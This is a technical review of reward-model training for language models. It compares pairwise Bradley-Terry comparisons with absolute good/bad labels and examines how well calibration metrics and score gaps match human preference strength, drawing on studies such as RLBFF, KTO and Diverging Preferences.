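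An increasing transformation of the scores can't correct true reversals, where people accept A more often than B but choose B when they see both, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Bansal and colleagues found reversals in 14.2% of their human judgments, but we can't tell how many were true reversals because different people gave the ratings and comparisons, and both were noisy. A better test would have the same people give both ratings and comparisons, then repeat both after a delay. If the correlation is 0.8 between the two rounds of ratings, between the two rounds of comparisons, and between ratings and comparisons, noise explains all the disagreement. If ratings and comparisons correlate at only 0.6, the correlation without noise would be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, assuming independent errors, and the protocols would measure partly different things.

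Yes/no labels make the conversion even harder. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of outputs had ratings above 4. If we call those outputs "good" and the rest "bad", two randomly chosen outputs get the same label 68% of the time.

Training on comparisons doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a single score per output can't represent criteria that change depending on which other output it is compared with. But a Bradley-Terry reward model can learn the average weight that people give to accuracy, detail and tone when they compare outputs, whereas an acceptability classifier learns the weights that people use when they see one output alone.

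## Training experiments on absolute labels and on pairs

If people judge single outputs and pairs by somewhat different standards, reward models trained on the two kinds of data should differ too. Several research groups have trained both kinds of model and compared them, mostly by accuracy, which here means the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the output that people prefer, or the one with the correct answer.

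*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, compared two kinds of training with imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce good examples. Models that learned from ranked outputs did much better than imitation learning, while models that learned to tell right from wrong did about as well as imitation learning. This doesn't show that labels are worse than comparisons of the same outputs, because the two kinds of training faced different tasks and the researchers used pairs even for the yes/no tasks. In another experiment, Askell and colleagues gave reward models preliminary training on other data before training them on a small set of comparisons. Presenting the preliminary data as good and bad examples instead of rankings raised the final accuracy by about 5% with 500 comparisons and 2% with 5,000.

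### Comparisons split into single labels

Chatbot users react to outputs in separate conversations, so a reward model trained on their reactions rarely gets both a good and a bad output for the same prompt. Han and colleagues worried that such a model couldn't separate reactions to the last output from reactions to the prompt or something earlier in the conversation. Before building their system at Meta, they tested this on Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. They kept only one output from each pair, chosen at random, and labeled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost.

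They trained one classifier on these single outputs, another on both outputs of every pair, and a Bradley-Terry model on the pairs. The Bradley-Terry model predicted new comparisons best, and the classifier trained on single outputs was about 3% less accurate. The difference shrank with more training data and became marginal above 100,000 samples.

However, as with all split comparisons, "good" in this experiment meant only "better than the other output", and nobody judged whether an output was acceptable.

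Real absolute labels could work worse or better than these labels made from pairs. Because Han and colleagues chose one output from each pair at random, every prompt was equally likely to get a 1 or a 0, so learning which prompts get good labels couldn't reduce the classifier's loss. A classifier trained on real thumbs up and down can reduce its loss a lot by recognizing the types of prompt whose outputs tend to get a thumbs up, which doesn't help it rank two outputs to the same prompt. On the other hand, real absolute labels don't depend on which other output each one was compared with.

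Sun and colleagues also used split comparisons to compare the two losses, in more than 12,000 set-ups. They generated outputs with six small language models and used an existing reward model as the annotator, treating its scores as the "true" ones. The simulated annotator made more mistakes when two outputs had similar scores, and its error rate ranged from 5% to 38%. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 outputs for each new prompt, and the researchers used the true scores to judge its picks.

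The classifiers generally picked better outputs than the Bradley-Terry models with 5,000 to 40,000 annotations. The Bradley-Terry models did better only when fewer than 10% of the annotations were wrong.

This result is surprising because the simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The classifiers were more useful even though, as explained earlier, split comparisons give them the wrong gaps between scores. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores. Sun and colleagues tested no other use, because repeating reinforcement learning in every set-up would have taken too much computation.

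They also had the annotator compare outputs to different prompts, which improved the reward models. This brings a "good" label closer to an absolute judgment, because the winner has beaten an output from anywhere in the dataset. The benefit was largest when outputs to the same prompt were similar. When each pair contained the two middle-ranked outputs out of ten, comparisons within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, and adding comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. Adding them helped much less when each pair contained the best and the worst of the ten. People may not be able to compare a poem with a bug fix consistently, though a program can do so easily.

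### Labels from judgments of each output

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing absolute labels. The researchers used an Nvidia dataset of 40,821 samples, each with a prompt and two outputs. Up to three annotators had each written a paragraph about each output, starting with how helpful it was. The researchers labeled an output "yes" if all three annotators called it mostly or perfectly helpful, and "no" if all three called it slightly helpful or not helpful. They trained one reward model on these labels and a Bradley-Terry model on comparisons from similar data with the same prompts and outputs. Both started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

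The researchers trained another reward model to judge specific qualities, such as clarity or factual accuracy. They used a language model to extract these "principles" from the written feedback and to identify whether the output satisfied each one. They kept a principle only if all the annotators had mentioned something similar, which reduced 1.2 million judgments to about 100,000, covering 1,414 principles.

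The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in style in hard pairs. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Training data | RM-Bench, easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
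|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons (Bradley-Terry) | 89.2 | 82.0 | 64.2 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes/no labels for helpfulness | 85.3 | 82.3 | 72.2 | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes/no labels for many principles | 85.5 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The helpfulness labels did about as well as the comparisons. Their 2.5-point advantage on JudgeBench amounts to nine pairs and could easily be chance. Compared with the helpfulness labels, the Bradley-Terry model was 3.9 points better on easy pairs and 8 points worse on hard ones, so style influenced it more. Its accuracy fell by 25 points between easy and hard pairs, compared with 13 for the helpfulness labels and 5 for the principles. This fits Tripathi and colleagues' finding that assertive or wordy text sways AI judges more easily when they compare two outputs. Part of the effect may be a real preference, since readers often like well-formatted answers,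 but the better-formatted answer in the hard pairs was wrong.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of using labels instead of pairs. Requiring three annotators to agree removes the borderline outputs, which are the hardest to label correctly. The labels for principles also record what was good or bad about the output, which a simple preference does not.

The researchers also gave the reward model trained on principles an advantage by telling it which quality to judge in each part of a benchmark, such as the correctness of the answer for mathematics. When they had it judge accuracy of information throughout, its scores fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench, where the model trained on simple helpfulness labels scored 71.4. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions they had used "ethical compliance", which hardly describes those questions, so some of the 76.3 may come from a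 lucky or well-tuned choice of principle.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on comparisons can predict labels. They collected 487 pairs in which three annotators agreed that one output satisfied a certain principle and the other didn't. The Bradley-Terry model, which wasn't given the principle, scored the output that satisfied it higher in 89.5% of pairs. The model trained on principles did so in 91.6%, a difference of about ten pairs. So when annotators unanimously give two outputs different labels, the two kinds of training order them nearly the same way.

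Ratings on a finer scale also do about as well as comparisons. In the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, the same annotators rated and compared the same outputs, and Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of judgment. They tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs:

| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring stated strength | 91.5 |
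| Comparisons, with a target for the score gap that grows with stated strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The researchers conclude that the format matters little if training uses all the information in the annotations. Training on both formats gave a better result than training on either alone. In early experiments, the researchers also inferred comparisons from the difference between two ratings, but this worked comparatively poorly. These experiments did not test yes/no labels, since the ratings had five steps and annotators saw both outputs when rating.

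The version with a target for the score gap subtracts 1, 2 or 3 from the gap inside the loss, depending on whether annotators called the winner "slightly better", "better" or "much better". This is the most direct attempt in these experiments to make the gaps match preference strength, but it was no more accurate than ignoring strength. Accuracy may not reflect improvements in the size of the gaps.

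### Log-odds or probability as the reward

A developer can use an acceptability classifier's probability p as the reward, or convert it into log-odds. *RLBFF*, by Wang and colleagues, uses log-odds. Its reward model outputs "Yes" or "No", and the reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No). Since the model almost always outputs one of these two words, P(No) is close to 1 − p, with p = P(Yes), and the reward is close to log(p/(1 − p)).

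Both versions rank outputs the same way, so they have the same accuracy on benchmarks, but they affect training differently. Log-odds stretch differences near 0 and 1, so raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the log-odds reward almost 18 times as much as raising p from 0.50 to 0.51.

The researchers trained language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the spread. Training makes outputs above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose three outputs have acceptance probabilities of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. If the reward is the probability, the middle output is exactly average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. If the reward is the log-odds, the three rewards are 2.20, 2.75 and 3.89, with an average of 2.95, so training discourages the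 middle output and encourages only the best one. With probabilities of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, the log-odds reward instead encourages the middle output and discourages only the worst one.

Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because training exploits the best outputs when most are good and explores when most are bad. In a simulation with groups of 16 outputs, those with p above 0.99 had 3.3 times the average influence on training when the reward was the log-odds and 1.9 times when it was the probability. Outputs with p between 0.1 and 0.9 had 0.73 times the average influence with the log-odds and 0.83 times with the probability.

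These reasons to expect better training don't depend on how strongly people prefer one output to another. They would hold even if nobody felt that the step from 0.98 to 0.99 was 18 times as important as the step from 0.50 to 0.51. Using log-odds also gives the most influence to outputs with probabilities near 0 and 1, where labels provide the least information about the size of a gap.

One version of the reward model, which reasons step by step before answering, shows how arbitrary rewards can be at the extremes. The software returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely next words. If "Yes" or "No" is not among them, the researchers set the reward to −50, partly to discourage extreme confidence. As log-odds, −50 would mean an acceptance probability of about 2 in 10²². As described, the rule also applies when "No" is missing because the model is almost certain that the answer is "Yes",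 so an output that should be at the top of the scale could be placed at the bottom.

One clear benefit of the log-odds over the probability is that an imbalance between "yes" and "no" labels only adds a constant to a well-fitted classifier's log-odds, and GRPO subtracts that constant. In the *RLBFF* data, 64.6% of the judgments were "yes". Balancing the labels for each principle did not change the JudgeBench score of 76.3 and lowered the RM-Bench score from 83.6 to 81.5, perhaps because doing so discarded more than half the data.

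Rewards of this kind can improve a language model. Training with the step-by-step reward model raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, from 44.0 to 55.6 on the Arena Hard v2 benchmark, while training with the Bradley-Terry model raised it to 47.5. But the Bradley-Terry model gave its scores without reasoning, so we can't attribute the difference to the labels alone.

### Labels that train the language model directly

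Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. It scores each output by the log of how much more likely the language model has become to produce it, and puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss. KTO and binary classifier optimization use the same kind of score but learn from good/bad labels.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model got 53.5% right after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. When KTO used only one output from each pair, the model still got 50.0% right. These labels also came from comparisons split into separate outputs.

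KTO's loss can't be expected to produce meaningful score gaps. Write s for an output's score relative to a reference point, after scaling. Leaving out optional weights, the loss is 1 − σ(s) for a good label and σ(s) for a bad one. If 80% of people call the output good, the average loss is

0.8 · (1 − σ(s)) + 0.2 · σ(s) = 0.8 − 0.6σ(s)

With the reference point held fixed, the average loss keeps falling as s grows, so no finite score minimizes it. The same is true of an output that 51% of people accept, for which the average loss is 0.51 − 0.02σ(s). Minimizing cross-entropy would instead give log-odds of 1.39 for the first output and 0.04 for the second. In practice, the scores stay finite because training stops and the probabilities of all outputs must sum to one, but their size has no simple relation to the share of people who accept the output.

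Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried adding a logarithm to KTO's loss, which turns it into cross-entropy. With this loss, whose scores have a clear meaning, the model's GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. Standard KTO may do better because it nearly ignores examples whose scores are far from the reference point, which limits the damage from wrong labels. The researchers warn that it may also ignore examples that are hard but correct.

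Binary classifier optimization, from Jung and colleagues, does use cross-entropy. When they split comparisons into individual labels, plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO. After they subtracted a constant from the scores, as described earlier, it did better than DPO in two of four combinations of language model and dataset.

They also simulated thumbs up and down by labeling an output good only if it had the maximum helpfulness score of 5. These labels are absolute because they don't depend on a rival output. A small language model trained on them with plain cross-entropy won 12.2% of comparisons against GPT-3.5. Subtracting the constant and correcting for the different prompts behind good and bad labels raised this to 16.2%. The prompt correction alone raised it to 14.8%, so differences between prompts matter when labels are absolute. The experiment by Han and colleagues had removed these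 differences by design.

### Right order, wrong gaps

The filter in *RLBFF* shows how a reward model can be accurate and still have the wrong score gaps. Suppose three people judge an output independently, each accepts it with probability p, and the developer keeps the label only if all three agree. Among the remaining labels, the odds of "good" are p³/(1 − p)³, so the log-odds are three times as large as for a single person. For the two outputs from earlier, which people accept 95% and 80% of the time, a perfect classifier trained on the filtered labels would have a score gap of 4.67 instead of 1.56. Every other gap would triple too, but the order of the outputs would stay the same, and so would the accuracy on any benchmark.

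Tripling the gap would make the predicted preferences badly wrong. If people choose the better output in 82.6% of comparisons, as the original gap predicts, the tripled gap predicts 99.1%. Both models rank the better output higher, so both correctly predict people's choice 82.6% of the time. But the average Bradley-Terry loss is 0.46 with the original gap and 0.82 with the tripled one, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting a 50% chance for each output.

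Benchmarks such as RM-Bench and JudgeBench couldn't show whether score gaps match the strength of people's preferences, even if they reported the loss. Each of their pairs has one right verdict, so there is no 60% or 80% preference to compare the gap with, and a larger gap looks better as long as the order is right. Training data can have a similar bias. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues left out the 22% of pairs with no overall preference before training. That makes sense for learning the order, but it removes the pairs from which a reward model could learn to give a small gap when the preference is weak.

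Bradley-Terry models also have trouble measuring large gaps. Sun and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error in these models' score gaps. The bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is close to the true probability that people prefer one output. The same small error in a predicted probability therefore causes about 25 times as much error in the score gap when people choose one output 99% of the time as when they are evenly split.

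Successful reinforcement learning is only slightly better evidence about gaps. In RLHF's usual formula, training depends on each gap divided by the penalty weight β. If every gap is three times too large, tripling β gives the same trained model, and developers normally choose β by trying several values. GRPO removes a uniform scaling error without tuning, because it divides the rewards by their spread. Uneven distortion could affect the result, for example if the gaps between jokes shrink more than the gaps between programs, but an average benchmark score would not show which prompts were affected.

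## Calibration studies of predicted probabilities against human frequencies

A reward model can rank outputs correctly and still predict the wrong probabilities, so its probabilities need a separate test. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. If an acceptability classifier gives each of 1,000 outputs a probability of 0.80, people should accept about 800 of them.

### Expected calibration error

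Most studies report the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group the predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 1.0, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |average prediction in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. In this invented example, a classifier scores 1,000 outputs and one person labels each output:

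| Bin | Outputs | Average prediction | Share labelled good | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.076, or 7.6%. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident.

One label per output is enough to measure calibration, because each bin pools many outputs. Chance still adds some error. With 1,000 predictions spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 3% on average.

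A useless model can also have a low ECE. People accepted 766 of the 1,000 outputs in the example, so a program that returned 0.766 for every output would have an ECE of zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out this flaw and describes the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the label, with "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0. The program's Brier score would be 0.179. A calibrated model that gave good outputs higher probabilities than bad ones would have a lower score, which is better.

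### Acceptance and preference

For an acceptability classifier, calibration can refer to p, which should match the share of people who accept an output, or to σ(g), which should match the share who choose A over B. A classifier can predict acceptance correctly and still get preference wrong. In the earlier example where people toss a coin if both outputs pass or both fail, a classifier that correctly predicts acceptance rates of 95% for A and 80% for B gives a σ(g) that is off by 25 percentage points.

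Conversely, a Bradley-Terry model can be perfectly calibrated on pairs even though σ(r) is meaningless for a single output, since the scores have no fixed zero.

*SWE-RM* (2025) defines calibration for single outputs, but its target is whether a software agent completes its task. Of the attempts that the reward model scores at 0.9, 90% should succeed. If only 60% do, reinforcement learning rewards these attempts too much. This argument for calibration applies when the reward is the probability itself. If the reward is the log-odds, the training objective is no longer the success rate, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

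*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated reward" in an unrelated sense, to mean the share of a reference model's outputs that the reward model scores below a given output. This share depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score gap would leave it unchanged.

### Overconfidence and its correction

Most training sets have one label per output, so an output that people would accept 80% of the time is still labeled either "good" or "bad". If the label is "good", the loss keeps falling as the prediction rises from 0.80 toward 1. A large network can therefore lower its training loss by memorizing labels and predicting each one with near certainty. Similar outputs with different labels limit this, unless the network finds an incidental detail, such as an unusual word, that separates them.

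If the network predicts 0.99 for new outputs that people accept 80% of the time, its average loss on them is 0.93, whereas predicting 0.80 would give 0.50. Its raw score for these outputs is also 4.60 instead of 1.39, which distorts the gaps between their scores and those of other outputs.

Platt scaling corrects this with two numbers, a and b, which a developer fits on labels held back from training:

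corrected probability = σ(a·s + b)

Platt scaling gives an overconfident classifier an a below 1. If the classifier's raw scores for A and B are 5.89 and 2.77, then a = 0.5 and b = 0 bring them back to 2.94 and 1.39. The constant b cancels when we subtract one score from another, so Platt scaling multiplies every gap by a, which can correct the unit of the gaps but not their relative sizes. If pooling different raters has shrunk the gaps between jokes more than the gaps between programs, Platt scaling does not correct that distortion.

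Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls. It sorts the held-out outputs by score and merges neighboring groups wherever the acceptance rate drops as the score rises. If three equally large groups have acceptance rates of 60%, 75% and 70%, it merges the last two and assigns them 72.5%. The method can change the relative sizes of gaps, but it needs more data. It also gives two outputs in a merged group a gap of zero, and if people accepted everything in the top group, that group's log-odds are infinite.

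Neither method can repair a reversal, where people accept A more often than B but choose B over A. Fitting the correction on acceptability labels improves only the acceptance probabilities. To predict choices, a developer needs some comparisons, and can use them to fit a in σ(a·g). Leaving out b ensures that the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B add up to 1.

### Errors in the predicted preferences

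Preference datasets usually store the winner of each pair first, which can distort the expected calibration error (ECE), as Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) show in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. Suppose a model gives A a 70% chance in each of 100 pairs, and people choose A in exactly 70 of them, so the model is perfectly calibrated. A researcher who looks up only the winner's predicted probability finds 0.70 in 70 pairs, which all count as correct, and 0.30 in the other 30, which all count as wrong. Both bins are off by 0.30, so the ECE is 30%. Calculated this way, the ECE is zero only for a model that is always certain and always right.

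Shen and colleagues avoid the problem of a fixed order by entering every pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. The first output then wins in 70% of the entries with a prediction of 0.70. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still uses a fixed order, with the preferred item always second, so its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range.

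With the corrected calculation, Shen and colleagues found that wrong training labels can lower the expected calibration error (ECE). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, where each pair has one labelled winner. The ECE was 18.3% with the original training labels and 8.6% when they randomly flipped 30% of those labels.

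Flipped labels pull a model's predicted probabilities toward 50%. If people choose A with probability p and 30% of labels are flipped, A is labeled better with probability 0.3 + 0.4p. A preference of 99% becomes 69.6%, and one of 80% becomes 62%. A model that fits the noisy labels perfectly would have score gaps of 0.83 and 0.49, instead of the 4.60 and 1.39 that match the original preferences. The noise probably offset some of the model's overconfidence, but it would also distort the relative sizes of the gaps, making the stronger preference's gap 1.7 times the weaker one's instead of 3.3 times.

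Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, used human choices as the reference, with one choice per pair. They compared ordinary training on a mixture of preference datasets with a method that adjusts each dataset's weight during training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was almost the same (72.4% and 72.3%), but adjusting the weights reduced the ECE from 2.8% to 1.4%. Their printed formula puts the winner first, as in the faulty calculation, but the results suggest that they calculated the error correctly. The faulty version would have given a lower error to the model with the larger gaps, but that model had the higher error.

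Zeng and colleagues' data support the claim that, among pairs with similar predictions, people chose the favored output about as often as predicted. This is narrower than their conclusion that the ECE reflects the degree of preference for each output. They had only one choice per pair, so they could not check the strength of any individual preference.

They also used each reward model to pick the best of four outputs and trained a chatbot on each model's picks. GPT-4 rated the chatbot from the better-calibrated reward model higher in 45% of comparisons and lower in 32%, with the rest tied. More accurate gaps between scores can't directly explain this result, because picking the best of four depends only on the order of the scores. The two reward models must have ranked some outputs differently.

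### Benchmarks with one correct answer

On a benchmark where each pair has one correct answer, calibration measures whether a reward model's confidence matches how often it is right. The model's error rate can be very different from how divided people are between the two outputs.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. It again uses RewardBench's labelled winner as the reference and includes each pair in both orders. All the methods had an ECE below 10% on the two model sizes shown in detail, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when they predicted probabilities further from 50%. Larger models improved less than expected on a score that penalizes confident mistakes, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

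One of these methods trains several small scoring networks and uses their average as the score and their spread as the uncertainty. If two networks give a pair of outputs gaps of +3 and −3, the average gap is 0 because the training data don't settle which output is better. If both networks give a gap of 0, the average is also 0, but the outputs may be equally good. The spread distinguishes these cases. A developer who treats every small average gap as a weak preference would confuse a lack of data with indifference.

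In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) come closer to ordinary user feedback. They used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had a language model judge each user's next message as a reaction to the previous output. In a sample of 10,000 of these messages, 17% contained negative feedback, 1% contained positive feedback, and the rest contained neither. After recovering some implicit praise and dropping the remaining unclear cases, they had 186,000 outputs sorted into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction.

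Their reward model is trained to estimate the probabilities that an output's level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, much like three acceptability classifiers with increasingly strict thresholds. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected level. The training loss requires no assumption about the distances between levels, but adding the probabilities treats the levels as equally spaced.

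Peng and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the score gaps on RM-Bench, where the reference is the benchmark's correct answer. They fitted a and b on half of the normal pairs and tested on the other half. The ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024. Accuracy was also higher for larger gaps. It was 77% or 78% for all pairs, depending on the model's size, and 87% for the half with gaps above 0.2. So the gaps indicate how likely the model is to be right. But because a and b were fitted on the same benchmark, the low ECE doesn't show that the original gaps had the right size, or that the same correction would work for human choices.

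Peng and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate positive from negative feedback on 948 new outputs. Their model did much better than Bradley-Terry models, partly because the test compares outputs from different prompts, across which Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero. They reported only the area under the ROC curve for this test, which doesn't measure whether the probabilities were calibrated.

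In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four outputs and only one is correct. They converted the four scores into the probability that each output is best, and compared these probabilities with how often the outputs were correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that a model's confidence tracks correctness less well in mathematics because a tiny error can make an answer completely wrong. A model that gave all four outputs 25% would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on this benchmark, although its probabilities would not identify the correct output.

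### Calibration on quality levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each output a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Its predicted preference for output A over output B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. The researchers trained one version on pairs alone and another on pairs with quality labels, which put bad outputs in the range 1 to 3, normal ones in 4 to 6 and good ones in 7 to 9. For general-purpose data, AI systems assigned these labels and people made simple corrections.

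On RewardBench, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.62% for the version trained on pairs and 5.18% for the version with quality labels. This ECE measures calibration on single outputs, against each output's correct quality level as verified by GPT-4o and people. It doesn't measure what share of people would accept an output or prefer it to another.

Accuracy on the same test also rose, from 81.0% to 90.9%. A model that always reported 96% confidence would have had an ECE of 15% at the lower accuracy and 5% at the higher one. The drop in ECE may therefore come largely from the higher accuracy. The quality labels also pushed the scores of good outputs into the range 7 to 9 and those of bad outputs into 1 to 3. This makes it easier to set an acceptance threshold, but the gap between a good and a bad output's scores then depends partly on where the researchers drew the boundaries.

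### Two calibrated models with different gaps

Let g be the gap between a reward model's scores for outputs A and B. If σ(g) equals the share of people who choose A over B for every pair, the model is calibrated on preferences. If a model is poorly calibrated, its σ(g) therefore can't be read as that share. A well-calibrated model's σ(g) may still differ from the share for some pairs, because two calibrated models can give the same pair different gaps.

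Suppose that many prompts each have four outputs like those in the table. A fine model detects everything that affects acceptance, while a coarse model detects only whether an output is long or short:

| Output | Length | People who accept it | Fine model | Coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| D | Long | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| B | Short | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| C | Short | 50% | 50% | 65% |

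The coarse model predicts 80% acceptance for long outputs and 65% for short ones, which matches the average rates at which people accept them. Both models have an ECE of zero, but they predict different preferences. The gap between A and B is 1.56 in the fine model and 0.77 in the coarse one, which corresponds to predicted preferences of 82.6% and 68.3%. The fine model also predicts that 68.3% of people prefer B to D, while the coarse model predicts that the same share prefer D to B.

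The fine model has the better Brier score, at 0.171 compared with 0.194. But a developer can't tell from a Brier score how much detail a model still misses, because the best possible score depends on how much people's judgments vary.

A model trained and tested on pairs can still have this problem. Suppose people choose the longer output 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 50% of the time in the other half. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of pairs is calibrated if it predicts 70% for all of them. It then gives every pair a gap of 0.85, but the correct gaps are 2.20 and 0. Thies and colleagues give the example of weather forecasts of a 30% chance of rain, which are right on average if it rains on 20% of those days in one season and 40% in another. Similarly, a reward model could be too cautious about programs and overconfident about jokes, or give large gaps to pairs that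 divide people, without any effect on its overall ECE.

Even if a classifier correctly predicted every output's acceptance rate, developers would still have to choose a noise curve to convert these rates into distances. A calibration test on acceptance labels can't show which curve predicts people's choices. It also can't distinguish a dangerous medical answer from a birthday poem in the wrong language if people accept both equally rarely.

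### Missing measurements for acceptability classifiers

None of these studies trained a classifier on people's own good/bad labels and compared its score gaps with how often people chose one output over the other. Peng and colleagues used levels that a language model inferred from users' messages, and measured calibration against correct answers. Meta's classifier predicts heart reactions, which are rare and differ from judgments that an output is acceptable.

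We therefore do not know which value of a would make σ(a·g) fit people's choices, or whether the same value would work for code, medical advice and jokes. A value near 1 for all three would support using the classifier's gaps directly as log-odds of preference. Different values would mean that a gap of 1.5 corresponds to a stronger preference on some prompts than on others.

A fairly small first test could collect 2,000 new human comparisons, one per pair, and group them by predicted probability into ten equally large bins. The observed frequency in each bin would typically be off by about 3 percentage points, so the test could reveal a large overall error. Repeating it for each type of prompt would show whether *a* varies. Checking individual pairs would take far more work, since even 100 people comparing the same two outputs would determine the share who prefer A only to within about 10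 percentage points.

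## Validation studies of score gaps against measured preference strength

Preference datasets rarely include 100 people's judgments of the same two outputs, but a few include judgments from three to five people per pair. That is enough to separate pairs people agree on from pairs they disagree on. If score gaps measure the share of people who prefer an output, they should be large where everyone agrees and close to zero where people split evenly.

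### Agreement among annotators

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, checked this with two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia's dataset of 1-to-5 ratings, Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between a person's two ratings as that person's preference. They counted a pair as divided if people disagreed about which output was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

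They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on each dataset and measured the size of the gap between the two outputs' scores on 500 new pairs, regardless of which output the model favored. The table shows the average gap for pairs on which nobody rejected the majority's choice and for pairs that most people called a tie. For the Bradley-Terry models, it gives the predicted preference for the favored output.

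| Training data | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref comparisons, aggregated | 79% | 66% |
| MultiPref comparisons, individual | 67% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2 comparisons, aggregated | 75% | 67% |
| HelpSteer2 comparisons, individual | 72% | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 ratings, aggregated | gap of 1.57 | gap of 0.86 |
| HelpSteer2 ratings, individual | gap of 0.68 | gap of 0.34 |

Every model's score gaps were larger for agreed preferences than for ties, so the gaps contain some information about preference strength. The averages for ties are above 50% and above zero partly because absolute gaps can't be negative, so errors in the scores don't cancel out.

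The model trained on aggregated ratings had an average gap of 1.22 on divided pairs, about halfway between its averages for ties and for agreed preferences. The average rose to 1.34 on the most sharply divided pairs, where some people significantly preferred one output and others significantly preferred the other. Zhang and colleagues report that the Bradley-Terry models' score gaps were about as large on divided pairs as on agreed ones.

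A model trained on ratings can be correct to give a large gap to a pair that divides people. Suppose two people give output A a 5 and output B a 1, while a third gives A a 2 and B a 4. The average ratings are 4 and 2, a difference of 2. If all three people instead give A a 4 and B a 3, the difference is only 1, although everyone prefers A. A perfect rating model would therefore give the divided pair the larger gap, because it measures the average strength of stated preferences, not the share of people who prefer A. For a Bradley-Terry model trained on individual choices, a large gap on a divided pair would be an error, since the gap should shrink as the split gets closer to even.

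Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small score gaps could identify the sharply divided pairs. On HelpSteer2, the ordinary models had an area under the ROC curve between 0.48 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance, whether they had learned from comparisons or from ratings. Two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref, and for the model that scored 0.40, divided pairs tended to have larger gaps than the others. Language models acting as judges also failed to separate divided pairs from the rest. One judge named a winner in 74% of the divided MultiPref pairs and in 73% of the pairs with an agreed preference.

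A single gap cannot reliably distinguish a tie from an even split, because both call for a gap of zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model on the 1 to 5 ratings to predict how likely an output was to get each rating. They flagged outputs that had a high probability of getting both 1s and 5s. This raised the area under the curve by 0.16 to 0.65, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell slightly, from about 68% to 66%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes another model that predicts a distribution of scores. The model's distributions had several peaks more often when people's ratings disagreed more.

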